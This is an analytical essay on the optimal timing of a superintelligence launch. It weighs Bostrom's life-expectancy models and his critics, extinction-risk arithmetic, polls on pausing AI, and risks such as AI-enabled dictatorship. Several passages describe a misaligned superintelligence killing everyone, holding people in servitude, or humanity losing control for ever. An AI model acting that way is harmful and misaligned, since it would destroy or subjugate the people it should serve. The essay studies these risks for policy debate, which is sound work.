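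The same reader also worried that people who followed Bostrom's advice would never launch, because those told to wait three years would be told the same thing a year later. But the remaining wait gets shorter, because the risk falls while the threshold for launching stays the same. Someone who starts with a 50 percent risk and a 9.4-year wait will face a 45 percent risk a year later, with 8.4 years to go. Bostrom does think that real people might postpone a launch indefinitely, either because they always shrink from an immediate danger or because the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

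A more serious weakness of the model is its constant death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Bostrom's model uses 2.5 percent, over three times as many. Both figures are compatible with an average of 40 remaining years of life, because real death rates start low and rise steeply with age, while his stays the same. If we put 0.75 percent into his formula, with 10 percent progress and no discounting, the threshold drops from 18.6 to about 6 percent, and the wait when risk starts at 20 percent grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The true wait is somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the model greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a delay of a few years. This criticism doesn't apply to the go/no-go model, because it uses only average lifespans.

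### Discounting, better lives and caution

With progress at 1 percent a year and a starting risk of 50 percent, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best wait from zero to 29.1 years. An extra year of ordinary life is trivial beside a 1,400-year life expectancy without discounting, but discounting reduces those 1,400 years to about 33 and the ordinary 40 years to about 18, which makes the extra year worth protecting. An immediate launch with a 50 percent chance of success is therefore worth about 16 discounted years, less than never launching.

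In this slow-progress case, the best wait depends heavily on the discount rate, whose value is hard to justify. At 1.5 percent the best wait is 3 years, and at 5 percent it is 55.7 years. Bostrom intends the rate to express pure time preference, which means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. Many philosophers think this preference is irrational. Anyone who agrees loses this reason for waiting but can still have others, such as the low death rates of the next few years. When progress is fast, the discount rate hardly matters.

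Bostrom also considers the possibility that superintelligence would make life better as well as longer. If each year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, immediate launch is again best in the case above, even with 3 percent discounting. Larger improvements have a limited effect. With 10 percent progress and 3 percent discounting, no improvement, however large, could justify an immediate launch if the catastrophe probability exceeded 34 percent, because waiting for the risk to fall would still be better. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner rather than later, because an impatient person wants the much better life to start soon.

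Most people are more cautious than these calculations assume. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this caution with a utility function in which a life twice as long is worth only about 1.7 times as much, based on studies of how people value extra years. He also applies a 3 percent discount rate and assumes that life is twice as good after the launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is then 8.4 years at 10 percent progress and 4.4 years at 1 percent.

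He concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the picture. He is right about the dates, but they don't show how much danger remains at launch. In the second case, people would launch with a 47.9 percent chance of killing everyone. A function based on ordinary choices about health seems unlikely to capture how people would feel about that risk.

### The old, the sick and the poor

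People would choose different launch dates. Someone who is dying cannot wait for a safer launch, and someone who lives in misery has less to lose if it fails. Suppose again that the catastrophe probability starts at 50 percent, safety improves by 10 percent a year and nobody discounts. Bostrom's formula then gives a person with five years left a threshold of 65 percent, so they should want an immediate launch. A person with 60 years left has a threshold of 13 percent and should want to wait almost 13 years.

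Many moral philosophers are prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody worse off. If they are right, policymakers should give extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, and so should favour an earlier launch than Bostrom's other models suggest. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

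The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. A prioritarian who thinks that people with few remaining years are unfortunate will give more weight to the old. One who thinks that people who have lived longer are already better off will give more weight to the young, who have reason to wait. Bostrom finds the second view implausible. He imagines two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he does not think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because they have lived less time.

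Bostrom spends longer on the idea that years lived after about 70 add little value to a life. If this is correct, the old have almost nothing to gain from longer lives and the young have a great deal to lose, so the best date to launch superintelligence is much later. He suspects that people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that usually come with it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it did not test whether they would accept a risk to everybody else to extend them.

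An old person who loves their grandchildren may prefer to wait for their sake. Bostrom replies that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. But the two losses differ, because an early launch that fails kills the grandchildren decades too soon, whereas a delay lets the grandparents die when they would have died anyway. People may reasonably care more about preventing the grandchildren's deaths.

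### Barnett and Andreessen

Other writers have made the same argument with less mathematics. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argued in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including the forum's readers and their parents, by delaying medical progress. He goes further than Bostrom by rejecting any ethical view that gives possible future people so much weight that people now alive hardly count. He would reject such a view even if he thought AI more dangerous than he does.

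Barnett compares a government that blocks medical progress to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head, letting the patient die. A critic replied that people ordinarily distinguish harming someone from failing to help them. A cancer patient can sue the factory whose pollution made them ill, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Barnett has a fair answer, since a government that enforces a pause stops other people from helping, which is worse than declining to help. But his comparison leaves out the danger from AI. Stopping a surgeon seems much less wrong if the operation might kill everyone in the hospital. Barnett admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, and many of the people he wants to persuade think it is high.

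The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, made a blunter version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he regarded as enemies of progress. He did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or how many people a given delay would kill.

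Some numbers make his accusation easier to judge. If superintelligence would end all deaths on the day of its launch, a year's delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. A launch that killed everyone would mean about 8.2 billion, so each extra percentage point of catastrophe probability adds 82 million expected deaths. If we count lives as Andreessen does, launching a year earlier is an improvement only if it adds less than about three-quarters of a percentage point to the risk. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would reduce the risk by more than this could make the same accusation against him.

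### Killing most people to extend the lives of a few

One objection on LessWrong starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows readers to interpret the catastrophe probability as the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. On that reading, the go/no-go model assigns the same value to a 96 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 96 percent of people, provided that the survivors live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would regard the second as monstrous. The critic adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children, so if the second is unacceptable, the first must be too.

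Bostrom answered that the model determines only when launching raises life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a risk of 97 percent acceptable. He also thinks that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected consequences are the same. He notes that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and random killing produces extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead.

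These are good reasons for distinguishing the two deals, but they do not show that the first is acceptable. As the critic pointed out, the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers, because launching still comes out as the best choice in them while a substantial risk remains. The objection does show that a rise in average life expectancy cannot by itself justify a launch. Bostrom seems to accept this, though some accelerationists argue as if such a rise were enough.

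### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, finds the omission shockingly elitist. He grants that waiting for every person on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban. But he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes what he regards as the most momentous step in history.

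The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides for themselves and risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who have refused. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on the forum that people can work out what different launch dates would mean for them without settling who should choose, just as a patient who has the final say still benefits from knowing the odds. He added that the decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know whether to push for an earlier or later launch.

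The reply answers the charge that he assumes a planner who can overrule everyone, but it does not explain who may launch when people disagree, as his own argument about age implies they will. An accelerationist could point out that dying people have not consented to a delay either, so no policy will have everyone's consent. The two sides are still not in the same position, because those who want to wait can launch later if they turn out to be wrong, while a failed launch leaves nobody to reconsider. A later launch would not help the people who die during the wait, though.

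Häggström also thinks that Bostrom measures the wrong thing. Bostrom's calculations concern how long and how well people would live, but people also want other things, such as a future for humanity. If you asked an average person what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, Häggström expects that they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He regards imposing such a gamble on people for their own good as unacceptable paternalism, even if they are confused about their own interests. His point about preferences is good, but his 95 percent figure comes from an extreme case in Bostrom's tables, where safety research achieves nothing and people do not discount the future.

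Nobody knows how many people share Häggström's concern for the future. A defender of Bostrom on the forum pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Critics replied that governments plan many decades ahead for nuclear waste and climate change.

Even a modest concern for later generations would make people wait much longer. One reader took the case with a 20 percent starting risk, 10 percent progress and no discounting, and calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the probability of catastrophe at launch would fall from 18.6 to about 6 percent. Life expectancy changes slowly around the best date, so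 people who wait several years longer give up rather little. Bostrom's reasons therefore don't support dates as precise as the ones he gives. Someone who counts all future generations equally with the living would wait far longer still.

### Doubts about the prize

Several readers thought that a life expectancy of 1,400 years was arbitrary and suspected that it drove the results. One argued that if Bostrom had chosen a million or a billion years, immediate launch would be optimal in the model in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", but said that even billion-year lives would not have that effect in his fuller models. The same is true of the simple model. With 10 percent progress, no discounting and a starting risk of 50 percent, extending life without limit shortens the optimal wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years, because once the potential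 gain is very large, the optimal wait depends on the chance of living to receive it.

Assuming a smaller gain in life expectancy changes the result much more. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the best wait in the same case would be 19.5 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on a cure for ageing, or something close to it, not just better treatments for cancer and heart disease. Nobody knows whether superintelligence could provide one, although Bostrom is surely right that it would speed up medical research. If clinical trials delayed the therapies until ten years after the launch, more people would die before receiving them, but the best time to launch would barely change, because the same ten-year delay would follow any launch date.

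It also matters who gets the therapies. One reader supposed that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by little more than four hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. If one person in ten received the treatment, the break-even risk in the go/no-go model would still be 77 percent, but nine-tenths of humanity would face that risk for other people's benefit. Such unequal access would badly damage the prioritarian argument, since the poor are the most likely to miss out. Bostrom leaves the question aside, except to acknowledge that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others.

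People might also cure ageing without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would favour a longer wait. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate he assumes, then by his formula the best wait, starting from a 50 percent risk with 10 percent progress, would grow from 9.4 to about 15 years. Critics complained that he models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such medical advances are. He replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Both are true, but less advanced AI may speed up medicine well before anyone launches a superintelligence, so a complete analysis would need an estimate of how likely these advances are.

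The worst outcome in Bostrom's models is death. Some readers fear that a misaligned system, or one that obeys only a few powerful people, could keep others alive in servitude or worse. Anyone who assigns even a small probability to such outcomes has a reason to wait that his calculations omit.

### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis leaves out a great deal. He sets aside the impersonal view, which also counts the people who would exist only if humanity survives, and on which much of his earlier work rests. He also ignores what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. And he writes as if someone could choose the launch date, although nobody has that control, and a badly designed pause might do more harm than the delay does good.

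For these reasons he endorses no policy. He told his critics that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but he thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth and so is worth examining separately. If he had to compress his findings into advice, it would be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once people have the actual system to study.

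Häggström thinks these disclaimers are inadequate. He accuses Bostrom of advancing a reckless conclusion while keeping the option of calling it a mere calculation, and he worries that policymakers will take it literally. Bostrom's wording partly supports this criticism. He states unconditionally that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and in version 1.0 of the paper he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the copy on LessWrong he calls this only "plausible". The weaker word fits his models better, since they give a definite answer only for a given probability of catastrophe and rate of safety progress, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

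## The case for waiting until alignment is solved

Bostrom's case for hurrying depends on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, a launch that kills everyone also prevents the lives of all the people who would have come later, which makes a much longer wait worthwhile. Bostrom worked out this argument more than twenty years before he wrote about optimal timing.

### What a percentage point of survival is worth

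Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with an apparent reason to hurry, which is that stars are burning their fuel while nobody uses the energy. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at once. Each century of delay in settling it therefore means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. He also gives a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible. If 10 billion biological people lived around each star instead, every second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives, more than a thousand times Earth's present population.

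Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should concentrate on safety rather than on speeding up technology, because extinction would eliminate a future that a delay would only postpone. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future would last one billion, a one-year delay reduces it by a billionth, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk reduces its expected length by a hundredth. Removing one percentage point of existential risk is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, and more if the future is longer. By the same arithmetic, a one-year halt to AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one part in a billion.

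Readers who distrust such numbers can use much smaller ones. If humanity would last only another 10,000 years, never leave the Earth and live no better than it does now, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would still add 100 years to its expected future. The argument holds as long as the future would be much longer than the delay.

The argument also depends on valuing that future almost as much as the present. Bostrom allows for some discounting, but the 3 percent a year in his later models is far too much for the argument to hold. At that rate, a four-month delay lowers the future's present value by 1 percent, so a 1 percent improvement in humanity's odds justifies waiting only four months. Many people also think that nobody loses anything when a happy person is never born, so for them the 10²⁹ lives are no reason to act.

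In the last part of the paper, Bostrom turns to people who hold such a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to sudden extinction. He compares that loss with the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, and concludes that on this view reducing existential risk is very important but does not override everything else. The result changes if some people now alive could live for a very long time. A singularity or a cure for ageing might come within their lifetimes, and Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent. These people could miss an enormous benefit by dying in a catastrophe, or of old age before the technology arrives, so they have to trade safety against speed. The timing rule that Bostrom published in 2026 quantifies this trade-off. An impersonal utilitarian, by contrast, should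 choose safety whenever the two conflict.

### When humanity's end moves too

Bostrom can count every second of delay as a loss because the stars burn out at the same rate whatever people do. The philosopher Toby Ord asks what happens if the timing isn't fixed in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He imagines a burst of progress that leaves everything, including science, the economy and moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been. Whether this does any good depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year sooner.

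Suppose humanity has five decades left and quality of life, in arbitrary units, rises by one each decade. A burst of progress then makes everything happen ten years earlier.

| | Decade 1 | Decade 2 | Decade 3 | Decade 4 | Decade 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Burst, end date fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Burst, end moves forward | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none | 14 |

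If an asteroid will end humanity after the fifth decade whatever people do, the burst replaces a decade at level 1 with a decade at level 6. If humanity will instead end because people invent a terrible weapon once they pass level 5, the burst leads them to invent it ten years earlier, so they lose the decade at level 1 and get nothing in return.

Ord counts asteroids, supervolcanoes and the death of the sun among the possible ends of humanity that have a fixed date. Progress could bring others closer, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources and slow decay through bureaucracy or decadence. He doesn't try to decide which kind humanity faces, and he stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He objects that historians of progress have shown in detail how much it has improved people's lives without asking whether it also shortens humanity's future, which can't be determined from their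 data. The same objection applies to Andreessen's manifesto but not to Bostrom's 2026 paper, which includes an explicit probability that the launch kills everyone.

Ord's result covers only a burst that advances everything equally. If somebody could hasten superintelligence and alignment research equally, the launch would be as dangerous as before, and people would lose a year of ordinary life if it failed. A company that trains larger models sooner does not speed up everything equally. If alignment research falls behind, the launch comes earlier and is more dangerous. Ord calls advancing some fields relative to others "differential progress". He is open to this, which he says might mean speeding up moral and institutional progress while delaying science and technology.

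People who favour speed rightly reply that slowing down can increase dangers that accumulate with time. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction depends only on how advanced technology is, and is highest at a stage when people can build terrible weapons but cannot yet defend themselves. With a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a society that takes 25 years to get through this stage faces a total risk of about 2.5 percent, and one that takes 50 years faces 4.9 percent. The danger of launching a misaligned superintelligence is different, because it comes all at once and depends on how well people have prepared.

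### Waiting risk against launch risk

A simple model can weigh the two kinds of danger against each other. Let h be the background hazard, here the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence wipes out humanity. As in Bostrom's model, the catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−rt) after t years of safety research. The only goal is for humanity to survive both the wait and the launch, and the chance of that is

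W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Let p be the catastrophe probability at a given moment. For each further year of waiting, people gain rp, because the launch becomes safer. They lose h(1 − p), because something else may destroy humanity before a launch that would have succeeded. They should launch when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

rp = h(1 − p), which gives p* = h/(h + r)

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 0.9 percent. A catastrophe probability that starts at 20 percent takes about 29 years to fall that far. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, with the same starting risk and safety progress and no discounting, the wait is 8 months. It is shorter because 2.5 percent of the people his model counts die each year, while the calculation here uses only a 0.1 percent annual risk to humanity as a whole.

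Launching immediately gives humanity an 80 percent chance of survival. Waiting 8 months raises that to 81 percent, and waiting 29 years to 96 percent. After a century it would still be about 90 percent, so on these numbers waiting much too long is a smaller mistake than launching much too soon.

| Background hazard per year | Yearly safety progress | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
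| 0.01% | 10% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 10% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.0% | 79 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% | 7 years |

The two moral views diverge widely in the fourth row, where the risk starts at 20 percent and safety improves by only 1 percent a year. The living people in Bostrom's model should launch at once, whereas someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait 79 years. That wait raises the chance of survival only from 80 to 84 percent.

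The third row could describe a government that fears losing a war. Such a government may care mostly about its own country's survival, and so face a hazard nearer 1 percent a year. It would then accept a launch risk over nine times as high as humanity should, and launch 21 years earlier.

These results assume that an aligned superintelligence would end the background hazard by permanently protecting humanity from pandemics, wars and other AI systems. They also assume that the value of the future does not depend on when it starts. That is roughly true if the future lasts for billions of years, but at present death rates about 1.8 billion people would die during a 29-year wait. Anyone who gives those deaths some independent weight will choose a wait of between 8 months and 29 years.

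The model also implies, oddly, that if safety research achieves nothing, people should launch at once, however dangerous that is. In that case r is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, because a constant hazard eventually kills everyone. In practice, people could try to reduce the hazard by other means, such as disarmament or better defences against disease, and they would be foolish to take a 99 percent risk of extinction before trying.

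### An early superintelligence that saves nobody

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for waiting without appealing to future generations. The two AI-risk researchers published a book in 2025 arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They accept that if superintelligence were going to save the sick and the old, some of them would die because of a delay. But they expect it to kill those people along with everyone else, in which case hurrying would save nobody.

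Both of them want the technology eventually. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about AI as fast as possible before he decided that alignment would not happen automatically. They would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They object to the idea that people must gamble now or give up the benefits for ever, because people could take the time to develop the technology properly.

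Their conclusion is partly consistent with Bostrom's, because waiting is also better in his models when catastrophe is very likely. If the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent, launching at once gives the average person 14 expected years in his go/no-go model, compared with 40 years without superintelligence. If safety also improves by 10 percent a year, the wait under his timing rule is about 16 years, even though he considers only people now alive. So most of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent has little reason to agree that an early superintelligence would save nobody, and would need another argument for a long wait.

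Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest ways to help people who are ill now. Biomedical research can continue without superintelligence, and they see great promise in gene therapy and cancer vaccines. Developers can build narrow AI for medical problems without working towards a general AI that surpasses humans. Patients who will die before the cures arrive can have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares think any AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore someone from a well-preserved brain.

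The medical suggestions would do some good however risky one thinks a launch would be. Brain preservation is much more speculative, because nobody has revived a preserved brain, but a dying patient has reason to choose it if it is more likely to work than a launch is to go well. If a launch had a 1 percent chance of going well, preservation would need only a 2 percent chance of working to be the better choice. If the launch had an 80 percent chance, preservation would almost certainly be the worse choice, so this advice too will mainly persuade people who already think a launch very dangerous.

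Yudkowsky and Soares, like Häggström, object to the lack of consent. As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick or their families whether they want to put the families in severe danger for a possible cure.

### Other dangers during the wait

A long wait helps only if nothing else destroys humanity first. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tries to compare the danger from superintelligence with these other dangers. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point.

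Ord estimates the other dangers in *The Precipice*. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 10,000 for all natural disasters together, and at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These risks accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to them. McAleese calculates that they and a few others total about 0.003 percent a year, which is 300 times less than the risk that a year of alignment research would remove. If these were the only other dangers, people could wait for centuries.

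New technologies look much more dangerous. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen dangers of human origin the same chance, and other man-made dangers 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8 percent, not far below the 10 percent he gives AI. McAleese treats each new technology as a step that humanity has to survive once, and an aligned superintelligence might help people survive the others if it came first.

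The order in which technologies arrive can therefore matter as much as the length of the wait. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and that success would make every later technology safe. Humanity then has an 80 percent chance of survival. If people develop all the other technologies first, they have a 92 percent chance of surviving until the launch, so waiting improves the odds of survival only if the launch risk has fallen below 13 percent by then. An earlier essay, *Differential technological development*, applied a simple model to a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. It found that hastening advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the risks most likely to cause extinction. The survey is now very old, and the benefit depends on first surviving AI itself.

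Ord's 8 percent, spread evenly over a century, is a little under 0.1 percent a year, about the hazard in the waiting model above. If McAleese is right that alignment research removes a percentage point of risk each year, waiting still reduces the total risk by a wide margin. But that rate is a guess with little evidence behind it, and progress may well slow, since getting from 2 percent to 1 percent is probably harder than getting from 50 to 49. McAleese sensibly concludes that an extra year of delay is probably worthwhile, but hundreds of years probably are not.

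Waiting could also change the launch risk in ways unrelated to alignment research. Hardware gets cheaper, which creates an overhang and may let small groups without safety staff build a superintelligence. A war between great powers could end whatever cooperation existed. McAleese mentions that the risk could also fall, because genetic engineering might produce much more intelligent researchers. They would probably advance alignment more than they would advance AI development, since alignment takes more foresight and less trial and error.

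The background hazard is unlikely to stay constant either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe weapons that rapid AI-driven research could make possible, such as pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect. They calculate that enough insect-sized lethal drones to kill every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. If AI speeds up the weapons research, halting AI development would postpone many of these weapons as well, which weakens the case for getting an aligned superintelligence quickly as protection. The worst arrangement would be a rule that stopped superintelligence but left everyone free to use AI just good enough to design pathogens, because people would then face the new weapons without the best defence against them.

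### Public refusal

Häggström wanted a solid majority of humanity to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a similar demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers give reasons that range from lost jobs and freedoms to extinction, and complain that companies are going ahead without broad public consent.

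The two conditions are independent. Scientists might agree that alignment is solved while most people still did not want a superintelligence, and the prohibition would then remain. Or the public might become enthusiastic while scientists still thought the launch unsafe. Both conditions are also vague, because the statement doesn't specify what share of scientists or voters would be enough. Opponents of lifting the prohibition could always ask for more agreement, and a few determined dissenters might make a temporary prohibition permanent. The statement's supporters can reply that the alternative is to let a handful of companies decide.

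Polls show widespread unease, but how many people want to stop AI development depends heavily on the question.

- *A ban and a pause together.* In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely US voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, as a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports 68 percent in favour and 25 percent against, with 63 percent support among Republicans. The pollster and the outlet are both progressive.
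- *A pause or continued development.* Public First polled six countries for Politico in mid-September. In the United States, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 percent wanted a pause, 31 percent wanted development to continue and 22 percent did not know. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, puts support for a pause between 45 and 51 percent across the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. People who chose the pause were agreeing that AI is already advanced enough.
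- *Four choices of pace.* Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans more options. Only 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent preferred to slow down.
- *A judgement about speed.* In an AP-NORC poll that appeared a week later, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow", according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

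Support for stopping therefore ranges from 30 to 68 percent, and it falls when people can choose to slow down instead. Very few people support acceleration, however the question is worded. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, mainly because most Americans think the United States must develop it faster than China and expect it to bring medical and scientific discoveries. Many of the same people want to slow AI down, but a national pause that let China take the lead might quickly lose their support.

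Most of these questions concern AI in general, and opposition to superintelligence in particular seems steadier. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that in September 2023, 63 percent of American voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers of the 2025 statement found 64 percent agreement with their demand and 5 percent support for the status quo. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), published just before that November's congressional elections, reports a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but none of the three polls suggests that companies have public consent.

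These polls are poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, since even a large majority can be wrong about the risk. They are more relevant to Häggström's objection about consent, though they leave out most of humanity, including China and every poor country.

### Whether solved alignment would be enough

Many people who oppose AI development fear things that alignment would not prevent. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. An aligned system does what its developers and users intend, so alignment would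 not reassure people who fear those intentions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise observe that many people who expect superintelligence think everything depends on alignment. These people believe that humanity will lose control for ever if alignment fails, and that aligned systems will solve every other problem if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the danger of losing control seriously but think this view leaves out too much. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they doubt that people could make good decisions at that pace.

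MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast. The United States would have dropped the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. They accept that people with superintelligent advisers might decide better than the Kennedys could have, but note that human brains and institutions would still limit how quickly people could make good decisions.

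MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest example of a danger that alignment leaves in place, and may even increase, is dictatorship. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems could do their work and were perfectly aligned with the dictator, that check would disappear. The systems might also stay loyal forever, so a regime could preserve its values long after its founder died. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about new weapons, the rights of digital minds, and who can claim resources in space.

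MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these problems can be left for an aligned superintelligence to handle, but others will arrive before one is available to help, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. Rival countries or companies might agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but once one of them has an obedient superintelligence, it has much less reason to share. Slow institutions also take years to reform, and there may not be that much time after the explosion starts.

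If they are right, the waiting model ends the wait too early. Suppose that researchers have reduced the launch risk to 1 percent, but that people still have a 10 percent chance of permanently ruining the future afterwards, for instance by letting a dictator take over. A launch would then have about an 11 percent chance of failing. If a year of work removes a tenth of either danger, another year on alignment lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is about as much as humanity loses to the background hazard in that year. Another year of political preparation lowers it by a whole point, so waiting would still be worthwhile.

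That calculation assumes preparation requires a delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not call for one. While AI development continues, governments can start on most of what they propose, such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries or drafting laws on digital minds. They also want developers to build AI tools that help people negotiate and make collective decisions, and a halt to all advanced AI work would probably slow the development of those tools.

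## The case for controlling the pace

MacAskill and Moorhouse want some AI tools to arrive early even if superintelligence arrives late. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom stated this kind of preference as a general rule, the principle of differential technological development. Under this principle, people should slow the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural dangers or other technologies.

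The principle fits his technological completion conjecture. Even if people will eventually obtain every important capability, they may still be able to choose which comes first. A vaccine does far more good a year before a new pathogen appears than a year after. Similarly, alignment methods are most useful if they exist before the first system that needs them.

Bostrom's recent work suggests that the length of a delay matters less than when it comes and what people do during it. Two policies might both produce superintelligence in 2035, one by slowing all AI research a little every year, and the other by letting research continue and then stopping it for eighteen months once developers have a complete system to study. On this view, the second would be much safer.

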